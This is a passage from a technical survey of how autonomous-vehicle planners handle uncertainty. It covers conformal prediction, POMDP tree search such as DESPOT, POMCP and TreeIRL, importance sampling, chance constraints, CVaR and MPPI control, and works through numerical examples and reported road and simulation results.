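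A better training score can help. *DD-MDN* (2026), a diffusion-based predictor of human movement, uses the negative logarithm of the probability density the model assigned to the observed outcome. This score is *strictly proper*, which means its expected value is lowest only when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. For a cut-in that happens 1% of the time, the average penalty is 0.056 if the model predicts 1%, 0.515 if it predicts 40%, and 0.070 if it predicts 0.1%. Understating the probability tenfold therefore adds only 0.014 to the average penalty, and a network may need a great many examples to learn the difference.

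Engineers can also correct the scores after training, as with the object detectors in the previous section. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes this approach from methods that penalize poor calibration during training and from methods that only flag doubtful predictions. Whichever method they use, checking a stated probability of 1% to within 10% of its value still takes about 10,000 comparable predictions.

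### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* does not rely on the predictor's own probabilities. It measures how large the predictor's errors have been and puts a margin of that size around each new prediction:

1. Run the predictor on N recorded encounters that played no part in its training.
2. For each encounter, take the largest distance between the predicted and actual path as its error score.
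3. Sort the scores and let r be the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and α is the permitted miss rate. The brackets mean rounding up.
4. Draw a tube of radius r around each new predicted path.

With 99 encounters and α = 10%, r is the 90th smallest score. The next road user will stay inside the tube with a probability of at least 90%, provided that the old and new encounters are *exchangeable*, which means that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, and in 90 of those cases it is no larger than r. The guarantee holds even if the errors don't follow a bell curve or the predictor is poor, although a poor predictor leads to a wider tube.

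The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new encounters, so coverage with one particular set may fall short of the target. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) gives a formula for how far. It implies that coverage typically differs from a 90% target by about three percentage points with 99 calibration encounters, and by about one point with 1,000.

Small miss rates require far more data because the radius is infinite if k is larger than N. For a miss rate of one in a million, a finite radius requires at least 999,999 recorded encounters.

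Average coverage is also a poor measure of performance in the encounters that matter most. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) found that prediction errors on three traffic datasets fell into a low-error group and a high-error group. The high-error group made up 5.9% to 42.3% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. If it made up 5.9%, a tube could miss every high-error case and still reach 90% coverage by containing 96% of the others. Likewise, a 90% tube could miss all of the 1% of drivers who cut in.

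A stricter target of 99.9% coverage would help, because the tubes would then have to contain at least nine in ten of the cut-ins. But if the radius is the same for every car, every tube will reach into the next lane, and the planner may never find room to overtake.

### When the car's plan changes what others do

Exchangeability can fail because the new encounters are in another city or in snow. It can also fail because engineers calibrate the tube while the car drives one way, and the car drives differently once its planner uses the tube. People react to the new driving, so the errors in predicting their movements no longer come from the distribution used to set the tube's radius.

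In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away when the car comes close. They chose a predictor that ignored this reaction. They calibrated one tube for 90% coverage on a pedestrian who did not react, which gave a radius of about 0.54 metres. When the car used that tube near a reacting pedestrian, coverage fell almost to zero. The guarantee no longer held, although leaving the tube did not necessarily mean a collision, since the pedestrian was stepping away from the car.

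Binny and Dixit found that the error can be in either direction. They simulated vehicles that all avoided one another, and compared calibrating once with recalibrating under each new way of driving. The table shows how often a vehicle left its predicted region.

| Scene | Permitted | One calibration | Repeated calibration | Repeated, with predictor retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles | 15% | 0.3% | 12.4% | 4.1% |
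| Three vehicles | 10% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 7.1% |

With two vehicles, the single calibration made the car too cautious, and it sometimes deadlocked. With three, the calibrated regions missed four times as often as permitted, though only 2.3% of runs ended in a collision. Repeated calibration came much closer to the target, but without retraining it slightly exceeded the permitted miss rate for three vehicles, and its regions began to change again when the researchers continued the process. The proof that the regions converge applies only if other road users react weakly enough to each change.

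Repeating the calibration also leaves a gap, because each new plan relies on data collected under the previous one. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues fill it with an extra margin. They bound how far other road users' paths can shift when the car's plan changes by a given amount. Let q be the radius just measured, r the one in use and κ the bound on how far others move per metre of change in the radius. If q is smaller than r and κ is below one, the next radius is

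r(next) = (q + κr) / (1 + κ)

In a test with simulated drones, the radius r started at 8 metres. With a measured q of 1.31 metres and κ of 0.6, the next radius was 3.82 metres, and by the fifth update it was about 1 metre. In the pedestrian simulation, the method kept coverage at the target with a final radius of about 0.78 metres. The drone test is weaker evidence of safety, because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions and even the methods without the extra margin had no collisions.

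The method needs a first plan that is already safe and a reliable value for κ. It also assumes that a small change in the car's driving causes only a small change in other people's. A driver deciding whether to yield may not behave that way, since they could go instead of waiting if the self-driving car approaches slightly more slowly.

Adaptive methods adjust the tube during the drive instead. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) tests whether new observations still look exchangeable with the calibration data. If they don't, it drops the old radius and controls the miss rate through feedback. In a simple version of this feedback with a 10% target, the computer widens the tube by nine units after each miss and narrows it by one after each success, so the radius can hold steady only if about one prediction in ten misses. This controls the average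 miss rate over time, but misses can still cluster in dangerous moments, and the tube widens only after the other driver has cut in.

*Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) calibrates separately in different regions of the predictor's input and adds an allowance for changes in how the car drives. It assumes that the car's driving affects how often each situation arises but not how large the prediction errors are in that situation. Separate regions could give cut-ins their own margin, but each region needs enough data. For a 1% miss rate, the conformal formula requires at least 99 recorded cut-ins, or about 9,900 encounters if one driver in a hundred cuts in, before any allowance for changed driving.

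## Choosing a manoeuvre by tree search

The car uses its predictions to compare manoeuvres. Some manoeuvres change what other drivers do and what information the car gets about them, so the car has to plan several decisions ahead to compare them well.

### Markov decision processes and POMDPs

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a model of repeated decisions. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(x′ | x, a) that action a leads from state x to state x′, and a reward r(x, a) for each step. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, and its *value* is the expected total of discounted rewards.

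In an MDP the car always knows the current state. A POMDP adds observations, each with a probability that depends on the true state, and the policy has to act on the belief b instead. Ye, Somani and colleagues set out the equation for the best achievable value in *DESPOT* (2016):

V(b) = maxₐ [ r(b, a) + γ Σ_z p(z | b, a) V(b′) ]

Here r(b, a) is the immediate reward averaged over the belief, and b′ is the belief that Bayes' rule gives after action a and observation z. Each V(b′) contains its own maximum, so the car can choose a different next action for each observation. An action with a slightly lower immediate reward can therefore have a higher total value if it leads to a better-informed choice later.

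### A merge with two types of driver

In the merge from the first section, suppose that 80% of drivers yield to a merging car and 20% close the gap. The car can wait one second before it has to commit. Merging has no penalty if the other driver yields, and a penalty of 100 if the driver closes the gap, which represents hard braking and an occasional collision. Dropping behind has a penalty of 10 for lost time, whoever the other driver is.

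The car can also edge towards the lane for a second, at a penalty of 1, and watch the other driver. A driver who is going to yield visibly slows down within that second 90% of the time, and a driver who is going to close the gap visibly slows down 5% of the time.

If the other car slows, which happens in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 73% of cases, the probability that its driver will close the gap falls to 0.01/0.73 = 1.4%. Merging then has an expected cost of 1.4. In the other 27% of cases that probability rises to 70%, merging has an expected cost of 70, and the car should drop behind. With no discounting, the values are:

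- Merge at once: 0.2 × (−100) = −20
- Drop behind: −10
- Edge, then decide: −1 + 0.73 × (−1.4) + 0.27 × (−10) = −4.7

Edging is best, although it does not move the car into a gap. Merging at once would be best if merging in front of a driver who closes the gap had a cost below about 19.5. An engineer has to choose that cost, and some planners instead set an explicit limit on collision risk.

### Monte Carlo tree search

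The calculation above uses a small tree that branches on the car's first action, then on the observation that follows, then on the car's next action. Real trees are much larger. With three actions and ten possible observations at each step, a tree eight steps deep has about 656 billion paths, far too many to evaluate in a tenth of a second.

*Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) builds only the promising part of the tree. Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TreeIRL*, describe it as four steps that the computer repeats until time runs out:

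1. Selection: start at the present situation and follow the tree downwards, choosing an action at each point.
2. Expansion: on reaching a situation that is not yet in the tree, add it.
3. Evaluation: estimate the value of the new situation, for example by simulating the rest of the drive with a simple driving rule.
4. Backup: go back up the path and update the average value and the number of visits for every action along it.

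Selection has to balance two aims. Trying the best action so far makes its estimate more precise, while trying neglected actions may reveal a better one. The usual rule picks the action with the highest *upper confidence bound*:

Q(a) + c √( ln N / N(a) )

Q(a) is the average result of action a so far, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries at that point in the tree, and c sets how strongly the search favours actions it has tried less often. Suppose that after 100 simulations of the merge, the search has tried edging 70 times with an average of −5, merging 20 times with an average of −20, and dropping behind 10 times with an average of −10. With c = 20, the scores are 0.1 for edging, −10.4 for merging and 3.6 for dropping behind. The next simulation therefore tries dropping behind, even though edging has the best average.

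POMCP, an algorithm from 2010, extends this search to hidden states. *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (Kong and Indelman, 2026) explains that each simulation begins by drawing one particle from the current belief. In the merge, about 80% of simulations would start with a driver who yields. The tree branches only on actions and observations, because the car will not know the driver's type when it has to act.

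The simulations also update the belief without explicitly using Bayes' rule. Of 1,000 simulations that begin with edging, about 730 reach the branch where the other car slows, and about ten of those contain a driver who closes the gap. About 270 reach the other branch, and 190 of those contain such a driver. These proportions match those in the hand calculation.

### Fixed scenarios

DESPOT, Ye and colleagues' method, draws all its random numbers before the search starts. It samples K *scenarios*, each with a starting state and a list of random numbers that determine every later chance event. For example, if a driver slows with probability 0.9 and the next number in the scenario is 0.37, the driver slows, because 0.37 is below 0.9. The tree contains every action but only the observations that occur in these scenarios. In the example with 656 billion paths, 500 scenarios would reduce the number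 to at most about 3.3 million.

The computer usually explores only part of this smaller tree. According to *HyP-DESPOT* (2018), which describes a version of the search for parallel hardware, DESPOT keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of each branch and follows the branches with the highest upper bound. The search stops when the two bounds at the root are close together or time runs out.

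The search can *overfit*. Deep in the tree, a branch may contain only one or two of the 500 scenarios, so the search can find a plan that suits the random numbers in those scenarios but would fail in most others. DESPOT therefore maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for the number of decision points in the plan, so it chooses a complicated plan over a simple one only if the gain in average reward exceeds the extra penalty.

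The scenarios must also share one tree. If a planner instead found the best plan for each scenario separately and averaged the results, then in the merge it would go ahead of every driver who yields and drop behind every driver who doesn't, with an average value of −2. No real plan can achieve this, because the car does not know which kind of driver it has met. Ye and colleagues make the same point about an earlier method, which optimizes an upper bound on the value instead of the value itself.

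"DESPOT: Online POMDP Planning with Regularization" reports that 500 scenarios can be enough for some large problems, including some with up to 10⁵⁶ states. DESPOT also drove an autonomous golf cart among pedestrians whose intentions it had to infer.

### Continuous observations

Sensors return continuous measurements, such as a speed of 24.31 m/s, and two simulations almost never produce exactly the same value. If every new value started a new branch, each branch would contain a single particle. The search would then plan from that point as if the driver's type were certain, and would overestimate how much one noisy measurement reveals.

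*Progressive widening* limits the number of branches according to the number of visits, N. A typical limit is kN^α, where k and α are constants. With k = 2 and α = 0.5, an action tried 100 times can have at most 20 observation branches, so each receives at least five simulations on average. POMCPOW, a solver from 2018, uses this limit. It adds simulated states to existing branches and, like a particle filter, weights each state by the likelihood of that branch's observation.

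### What the guarantees cover

POMCP converges to the best action if the number of simulations grows without limit, but this gives little assurance about what it will choose within a tenth of a second. Ye and colleagues note that the search can neglect good actions after a few unlucky results, and that its worst-case running time is a tower of exponentials.

DESPOT guarantees that, with high probability, a plan's true value is not too far below its average over a finite number K of sampled scenarios. The gap grows with the number of decision points in the plan and shrinks as K rises. If some simple plan is nearly optimal, the number of scenarios needed is roughly proportional to the size of that plan, with a logarithmic factor for the numbers of actions and observations.

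The guarantee is weak at the sample sizes planners use. In the tree with three actions, ten observations and eight steps, a plan with ten decision points might earn the highest possible reward in all 500 scenarios. Even then, the bound guarantees with 95% confidence only that the plan's true value is at least 1% of the way from the worst possible value to the best. With 50,000 scenarios, the figure is about 84%. The justification for using 500 scenarios therefore comes from experiments.

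Kong and Indelman analysed tree search after a finite number of simulations. The usual proof for averages fails here because the samples are not independent, since each simulation's actions depend on earlier results. The search also keeps changing its policy as it learns, so early and late results have different expected values. They replaced the logarithm in the upper confidence bound with a term that grows faster. In the version they implemented, the bonus for neglected actions is proportional to

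N^¼ / √N(a)

After 10,000 visits, this bonus is about three times the usual one with the same constant, so the search explores more. With it, the error of the value estimate shrinks at best in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of simulations, as in ordinary Monte Carlo estimation.

The proof requires a fixed planning horizon, bounded rewards and a minimum probability for any observation that can occur. The last condition is awkward for driving, where some of the most important observations are very rare. For continuous sensors, the solver groups similar readings, and the proof also requires similar readings to lead to similar beliefs and similar beliefs to have similar values. The result does not apply to standard POMCP or POMCPOW.

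Kong and Indelman tested their solver on a robot that moves along a line and sees better near a light. The solver planned three steps ahead with 5,000 simulations. At confidence levels from 80% to 90%, the bound on its error was about 2.0, but all possible values in this problem lie between 0 and 2.85, so the bound excludes very little. By their formula, the limited number of simulations contributes only 0.07 to 0.10 of the bound. The remaining 1.92 comes from grouping the sensor readings, and extra simulations would reduce this part only if they made the groups finer. The modified solver earned an average reward of 6.04, about the same as POMCPOW's 6.09.

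These results also treat the particles at the root as the exact belief, so they leave out the error from having too few particles. An earlier convergence proof covers weighted particles, but the algorithm it analyses expands every node of its tree and is practical only for toy problems. None of the proofs covers errors in the model of how people drive.

### Tree search on public roads

Motional, a self-driving car company, has tested a tree-search planner called TreeIRL in ordinary traffic in Las Vegas. Tomov and colleagues believe it was the first planner based on MCTS to drive on public roads. TreeIRL controls only the car's speed along its lane. It plans eight seconds ahead and chooses one of five rates of change of acceleration for each half second, which gives about 150 billion possible sequences. The search runs 400 simulations and passes 100 candidate trajectories to a neural network,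 which picks the most human-like one. The network learned from 1,360 hours of expert driving.

The planner has to finish within 100 milliseconds, which shaped its design. A learned driving policy took 692 milliseconds to evaluate new situations and complete the trajectories, while a simple car-following formula took 10 milliseconds.

Despite its name, the Monte Carlo tree search does not sample the uncertainty in the scene. Its state contains the positions, speeds and accelerations of the car and the vehicle ahead, all treated as known, and no hidden states. For other road users it uses only the single most likely predicted path, which stays the same whatever the car does. The car-following formula is deterministic too, so the only random numbers in the search are tiny ones that break ties.

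In the merge example, the other driver will most likely yield, so a planner that considered only the most likely future would merge at once, even though that choice has the lowest value of the three, −20. Similarly, if the predictor gives a 40% chance that a car will cut in and a 60% chance that it will stay in its lane, TreeIRL's search ignores the cut-in. The self-driving car can still react once the prediction changes, because it replans at least ten times a second. The scoring network also takes the whole scene as input and may have learned some caution from human drivers.

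The road tests covered 536 miles, half of them with TreeIRL. The rest were driven with the tree search without the network, or with one of two versions of DriveIRL, an older planner that gives the network a fixed set of speed profiles. One version, DriveIRL-Safe, first removes profiles that appear to lead to a collision. A safety driver took over whenever the car's behaviour seemed unsafe.

| Planner | Road miles | Safety takeovers | Miles per takeover | Front collisions per 100 simulations |
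|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeIRL | 268.4 | 15 | 17.9 | 3 |
| Tree search alone | 115.8 | 15 | 7.7 | 4 |
| DriveIRL-Safe | 87.9 | 13 | 6.8 | 3 |
| DriveIRL | 64.3 | 45 | 1.4 | 5 |

TreeIRL went more than twice as far between takeovers as the search alone. With 15 takeovers each, both rates have a relative error of about 26%, so the true ratio could be from just over one to nearly five. No takeover of TreeIRL was due to a cut-in or the vehicle ahead. The differences on the road were much larger than in simulation, partly because takeovers measure how safe the driving felt. When the team replayed the situations in simulation, they found that many of the takeovers had not prevented a collision.

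### Assuming that uncertainty disappears

Between TreeIRL's single future and a full POMDP search lies an approximation called QMDP. It takes the present uncertainty into account when choosing the first action, but assumes that the car will know the true state from then on. The computer samples K scenarios, finds the best continuation for each one separately, and averages:

Q(b, a) ≈ (1/K) Σₖ [ r(x, a) + γ Vₖ(x′ₖ) ]

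Vₖ is the best value achievable from the next state x′ₖ when the scenario is known to be k. After the first action, each scenario can have its own plan, so the computer can search the scenarios in parallel.

This assumption causes a problem if the merging car has one more option. Suppose it can use its one-second delay to hold a steady speed without signalling, at a penalty of 0.5. The other driver then has nothing to react to, so the wait gives the car no new information.

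| First action | QMDP value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Merge at once | −20 | −20 |
| Drop behind | −10 | −10 |
| Edge, then decide | −3 | −4.7 |
| Wait, then decide | −2.5 | −10.5 |

QMDP selects waiting because it assumes that the driver's type will be known a second later whatever the car does. Under that assumption, an action that would reveal the type is not worth its extra penalty. The car therefore knows no more about the driver when it has to decide, and it must drop behind.

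*Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the approximation to make planning much faster on an ordinary processor. The planner chooses among nine manoeuvres, each combining one of three reference paths with a sideways shift of −1, 0 or +1 metre. Each manoeuvre lasts two seconds, and the search looks eight seconds ahead. A neural network predicts how other road users may move, and each of 64 scenarios fixes one path for every road user over the whole period.

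This is a stronger assumption than knowing the other driver's type. After the first two seconds, the search for each scenario runs with every other car's braking and turning known in advance. The other cars also keep to their sampled paths whatever the self-driving car does, so edging towards a lane to test a driver's reaction would have no benefit in this search.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the planner cannot fully account for actions that gather information, but point out that it still learns passively, because the car receives new observations before it plans again. They also tried adding a reward for reducing uncertainty. On a standard test problem in which a rover decides which rocks to inspect, this version scored 16.8 and took 4 milliseconds, compared with 13.4 and 661 milliseconds for DESPOT. The added reward can therefore restore some of the lost incentive to gather information,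 at least in a problem where the rocks do not react.

For driving, they tested the planner in simulations based on nuPlan, a collection of recorded city traffic. The score, out of 100, combines safety, progress and compliance with traffic rules. The table shows results with simulated traffic that reacts to the car. All three planners used 64 scenarios.

| Planner | Regular scenes | Hard scenes | Planning time |
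|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Drive, serial POMDP search | 93.0 | 83.1 | 503 ms |
| HyP-DESPOT, parallel POMDP search | 93.1 | 82.8 | 259 ms |
| Vec-QMDP | 93.2 | 84.2 | 14 ms |

The planner runs much faster but drives only slightly better. Giving it more than 14 milliseconds did not raise its score further. The times were measured on a server processor and exclude prediction, which brings the total to 65 milliseconds.

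Vec-QMDP also had slightly better collision scores than HyP-DESPOT in tests where the surrounding traffic replayed its recorded movements. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that the approximation preserves safety. But a planner that tests other drivers' reactions has no advantage when nobody reacts, so the result does not show how much the approximation would reduce safety in a real merge.

### Rare behaviour inside the planner

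A planner's scenarios can miss rare behaviour, just as a predictor's samples can. If one driver in 1,000 accelerates into a gap that another car is entering, the chance that no such driver appears is 61% with 500 scenarios and 94% with 64. A faster search does not reduce this risk. Jin and colleagues report that Vec-QMDP evaluates more than 10,000 futures and suggest that this lets it detect unlikely dangers such as aggressive cut-ins, but all those futures come from the same 64 scenarios and cannot include a behaviour that the scenarios lack.

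The effect on decisions can be large. Suppose merging carries a penalty of 1,000 if the driver accelerates into the gap and 1 otherwise, while waiting carries a penalty of 1.5. The true expected penalty for merging is 2.0, so the car should wait. In 61% of planning cycles, however, the 500 scenarios contain no such driver, and the planner estimates the penalty for merging at 1.0 and merges. If it draws new scenarios in every cycle and cannot abandon a merge once begun, the chance that it waits through ten cycles is less than one in 10,000.

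Luo, Bai and colleagues (2016), in *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty*, added importance sampling to DESPOT. Their planner, IS-DESPOT, draws dangerous scenarios more often than they would occur and multiplies their rewards by the usual weights. They also derived the best sampling distribution for estimating the value of a given plan:

q(x) ∝ b(x) √( E[v | x]² + Var[v | x] )

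Here v is the total reward for following the plan from starting state x. A state should get more samples if it is likely, if its expected reward or penalty is large, or if its outcome varies a lot.

In the example, this puts the dangerous driver in half of the scenarios instead of one in 1,000. Each scenario with the dangerous driver has a weight of 0.002 and contributes a cost of 0.002 × 1,000 = 2. Each ordinary scenario has a weight of 1.998 and contributes 1.998. The estimate is therefore 2.0 whatever mix of scenarios the planner draws, so the car waits in every cycle.

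The example works so well because the rewards were known in advance. In practice the planner has to estimate them, so Luo and colleagues learn the sampling distribution offline. The planner also has to compare many plans using the same set of scenarios. Luo and colleagues prove that a distribution suited to one plan works for others if the averages and variances of their rewards are similar from every starting state. Merging and braking may not meet this condition, because a driver who accelerates into the gap endangers a car that merges but hardly affects one that stays behind.

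IS-DESPOT keeps DESPOT's guarantee, but the error term grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. If the planner halves the sampling probability of ordinary behaviour at each of eight steps, a future with only ordinary behaviour has a weight of 2⁸ = 256, and the error term is 256 times as large for the same number of scenarios. In experiments, Luo and colleagues found that importance sampling significantly improved planning on tasks with rare but critical events. In some cases they got better results by dividing the weights by their total, which adds a small bias but often reduces the variance.

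Later driving planners have applied the idea to other road users. *LEADER* (2022) learns which driver behaviours lead to hazards, so that the planner can emphasize them. Vec-QMDP uses importance sampling only after its tree search, when it turns the chosen manoeuvres into an exact trajectory. It identifies the road users whose paths may cross the car's and samples their hazardous intentions more often. To save time, it divides 64 new scenarios into groups of eight and tests each candidate trajectory only within its own group.

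With so few scenarios, this approach can miss the ordinary case instead of the dangerous one. Suppose five nearby drivers each have a 10% chance of doing something hazardous, and the planner raises this to 50%. All five behave normally in 59% of real encounters but in only 1 in 32 sampled scenarios. If the planner samples eight scenarios, there is a 78% chance that none of them shows all five behaving normally, and the planner may then brake for hazards that usually would not arise.

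## Limiting the collision risk of a planned path

The planners in the previous section treat a collision as a penalty and weigh it against delay, so they will accept some risk of a crash whenever that saves enough time. If a collision counts as much as 10,000 seconds of delay, a planner will accept a one-in-10,000 risk to save just over a second, and a one-in-1,000 risk to save just over ten. A larger penalty makes the car more careful, but the risk it accepts still grows with the time it can save.

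Some engineers therefore set a separate limit on the probability of a collision. Others use no probabilities and require the car to stay safe under the worst behaviour they think it reasonable to expect from other road users.

### Chance constraints and conditional value at risk

A *chance constraint* requires the modelled probability of a collision to stay below a set limit α. The planner looks for the cheapest path that meets this requirement:

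minimize cost(path), subject to P(collision along the path) ≤ α

With α at 1%, the planner rejects a path with a 2% collision risk, however much time it would save. Below the limit, risk doesn't affect the choice of path unless the cost function also includes it, so the planner tends to accept risk up to the limit wherever a riskier path is faster.

The constraint also doesn't account for the severity of a collision. Suppose one plan has a 0.5% chance of scraping a parked car, with a loss of 100, and another has a 0.5% chance of hitting a pedestrian, with a loss of 10,000. Each has a loss of 1 if there is no collision, and both satisfy a 1% limit on collision probability. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average loss over the worst share β of outcomes, differs between them. With β = 1%, half of the outcomes in the average are collisions, so CVaR is 50.5 for the first plan and about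 5,000 for the second.

*Risk-Averse Receding Horizon Motion Planning for Obstacle Avoidance using Coherent Risk Measures* (2022) writes CVaR as a minimum over a threshold z. With β as the share of worst outcomes, the formula is

CVaR(X) = min over z of { z + E[max(X − z, 0)] / β }

The z that gives the minimum is the *value at risk*, the smallest cost that outcomes exceed with a probability of at most β. In the example it is 1 for both plans, so the first plan's CVaR is 1 + 0.005 × 99 / 0.01 = 50.5. CVaR equals the expected cost when β is 100% and approaches the worst-case cost as β shrinks. *Risk-Aware Motion Planning in Partially Known Environments* (2021) argues that the expected cost ignores how bad the tail is and that the worst case is too conservative, so a planner may use a β between these extremes.

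Value at risk is a poor limit by itself. If two manoeuvres each have an independent 0.8% chance of costing 100 and otherwise cost nothing, each has a value at risk of zero at the 1% level. The chance that at least one incurs the cost is 1.6%, so the pair has a value at risk of 100. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017) criticises value at risk for this, since a sensible measure should never rate a combination as riskier than the sum of its parts. CVaR meets this requirement, and in the example it is 80 for each manoeuvre and about 101 for the pair.

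Estimating CVaR by sampling is difficult because only the tail contributes. With 500 rollouts, the worst 1% consists of five.

### From time steps to a whole path

A planner often has a collision probability for each time step and needs one for the whole path. If a path has 50 time steps with a collision probability of 0.1% each, the total depends on how the steps are related:

- The union bound adds the probabilities, which gives 50 × 0.1% = 5%. The true probability of a collision at any of these steps cannot be higher.
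- If the steps are independent, the probability is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 4.9%.
- If they are fully dependent, so that the car collides at every step or at none, it is 0.1%.

The true collision risk depends on what causes the errors. If the map shows a wall 30 centimetres from its true place, the car is too close to it at every step, and 50 steps are hardly riskier than one. Gusts that push a drone in a new direction at each step cause errors that are closer to independent. A planner that uses the union bound with a 1% risk limit would reject the path even if the true risk were only 0.1%.

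*Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Janson, Schmerling and Pavone, 2015) points out that smaller time steps make this worse. If the planner divides the same path into 500 steps, each still has a collision probability of about 0.1%. The sum rises to 50%, and the estimate that assumes independent steps rises to 39%, although the path has not changed. With small enough steps, both methods would reject every path. Large steps can make them underestimate the risk, because the car can clip a corner between two steps.

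In one test problem, the planned paths had a true collision probability of 1.0% on average. Adding the risks at each step gave an estimate of 22.7%, and treating the steps as independent gave 20.4%. A more careful approximation, which calculates the risk at each step given that the previous step was free of collision, gave 2.0%. In another problem, the same approximation gave 0.59% when the true figure was 0.66%, so it can also underestimate the risk.

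### Monte Carlo Motion Planning

Janson and colleagues avoid the problem by simulating whole drives, which automatically include any dependence between time steps. Their planner works as follows:

1. Enlarge every obstacle by a safety margin and find the cheapest path around the enlarged obstacles, ignoring uncertainty.
2. Simulate the vehicle following this path many times, with random disturbances and sensor noise. The share of simulations that hit a real obstacle, without the margin, estimates the collision probability.
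3. If the estimate is above the limit, increase the margin. If it is below, reduce the margin.
4. Plan again and repeat, halving the range of possible margins each time.

For example, with a 1% limit and margins from 0 to 2 metres, the planner first tries 1 metre. If that path has a risk of 0.2%, it tries 0.5 metres next, and if the risk is then 3%, it tries 0.75 metres. The simulated vehicle has a feedback controller that steers it back towards the path. Without the controller, disturbances would accumulate and the planner would overestimate the risk.

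Simply counting collisions would take about 9,900 simulations to estimate a 1% risk with a relative error of 10%, and the planner would have to repeat them for every margin. Janson and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number. For each place where the path passes close to an obstacle, they calculate the likeliest series of disturbances that would push the vehicle into it. They then centre the random disturbances on that series and reweight the results to correct for this shift.

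They combine this with a *control variate*, a quantity that tends to rise and fall with the number of collisions and whose true average is known. Theirs is a simplified collision count, h, in which flat walls stand in for the obstacles. Without importance sampling, the corrected estimate would be

p̂ − c(h̄ − θ)

Here p̂ is the share of simulations with a collision, h̄ is the average of h over all the simulations, θ is the true average of h, and c is a constant fitted to the simulations. If h̄ is above θ, the sample probably contains too many collisions, so the formula lowers the estimate. θ is calculated by adding up probabilities over time steps. Even if this sum is far too high as a collision probability, it is still useful for the correction. The correlation between h and actual collisions was about 0.8, which alone removes 0.8² = 64% of the variance, as much as nearly tripling the number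 of simulations would.

On average, the planner needed about 1,700 to 3,000 simulations for all the margins together. A complete run took roughly 5 to 10 seconds on a single processor, excluding advance preparation. This is too slow for a car that replans ten times a second, although the simulations could run in parallel.

A small change in the margin can change the risk abruptly. On one map, a slightly larger margin closed a gap between two obstacles, so the planner switched to another route and the risk fell from 1.5% to 0.3%. To use the full 1% allowance, the researchers had the planner block the riskier route and search again with smaller margins on the safer one.

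The estimates converge to the collision probability under the model, but the model in these tests has fixed obstacles, linear equations of motion and Gaussian noise. Monte Carlo simulation could handle other models, but Janson and colleagues leave open whether the variance can be reduced as effectively for them.

### Why a planner's limit is not a crash rate

A planner that produces ten plans a second makes 36,000 an hour. If each plan has a collision probability of one in 10,000, multiplying the two gives 3.6 crashes an hour, far more than any usable car would have.

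As the first section explained, successive plans share most of their risk, and the car replaces most plans before the predicted danger arrives. For example, a pedestrian who might step into the road in four seconds adds to the risk of about 40 plans before then.

If the collision probabilities were calibrated, adding them up over only the first tenth of a second of each plan, the part the car drives, would give the expected number of crashes. At two crashes per million miles, the human rate used in the first section, a car averaging 30 miles an hour crashes once in about 16,700 hours, or 600 million planning cycles. To match that rate, the risk in the driven part of each plan would have to average less than two in a billion, which is about 60,000 times below the planner's limit and too small to measure with a few hundred rollouts.

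The limit does not guarantee a low crash rate either. A path can satisfy the limit and still lead the car to a position where every available path exceeds it, and the planner must then choose the least dangerous one. Lowering the limit makes the car more cautious, but the planner's own figures do not measure how many crashes this prevents.

### Sampling-based control

*Model predictive path integral control* (MPPI) uses random samples to choose the vehicle's steering and acceleration commands. The robot whose risk estimates Serfling and colleagues checked used a version of it. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Speed Forward and Reverse Tractor-Trailer Driving with Learned Vehicle Dynamics*, describe the standard method. The controller starts with the commands left over from its previous plan, adds random noise to create K different sequences, and simulates the vehicle's motion under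 each. If S_k is the total cost of rollout k and S_min is the lowest cost of any rollout, the rollout's weight is

w_k = exp[−(S_k − S_min)/λ] / Σⱼ exp[−(S_j − S_min)/λ]

The costs include a correction for sampling around the previous plan. The new plan is the weighted average of all K command sequences. The vehicle carries out the plan's first command, and the controller begins again.

The constant λ, called the temperature, determines how strongly the average is weighted towards low-cost rollouts. If three rollouts have costs of 10, 11 and 15, a temperature of 1 gives them weights of 73%, 27% and 0.5%. A temperature of 10 gives 40%, 36% and 24%, and a temperature of 0.1 gives almost all the weight to the lowest-cost rollout.

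The method needs no derivatives, so the cost can jump when a rollout touches an obstacle. Rollouts can also run in parallel. According to *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* (2025), the navigation software of ROS 2, a widely used robotics toolkit, includes a planner based on MPPI.

In the basic method, the samples vary only the vehicle's own commands. The controller compares 500 ways of driving through one assumed future, so the share that collide does not estimate the probability of a crash. To apply a chance constraint, the controller must also calculate the risk of each candidate path. *XR-DT* (2025) adapts MPPI to a chance constraint and simulates each command sequence with random motion.

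Averaging safe rollouts can also produce an unsafe plan. Palladino, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *OA-MPPI* that if one rollout passes to the left of a pillar and another to the right, their average may lead straight into it.

Tests on ground vehicles have mostly examined the model of the vehicle's motion. In *Adapting Generalist Vehicle Models for High-Speed MPC Across Terrains* (2026), the controller compares 600 command sequences over the next second and replans 37 times a second. The researchers adjusted its vehicle model with about five minutes of real driving on each surface, which were road, gravel, grass and mulch. Chen, Shen and colleagues tested a simulated tractor and trailer, which can easily jackknife in reverse. They used MPPI throughout, and replacing hand-derived equations with a neural network raised the completion rate in seven of eight reversing tests.

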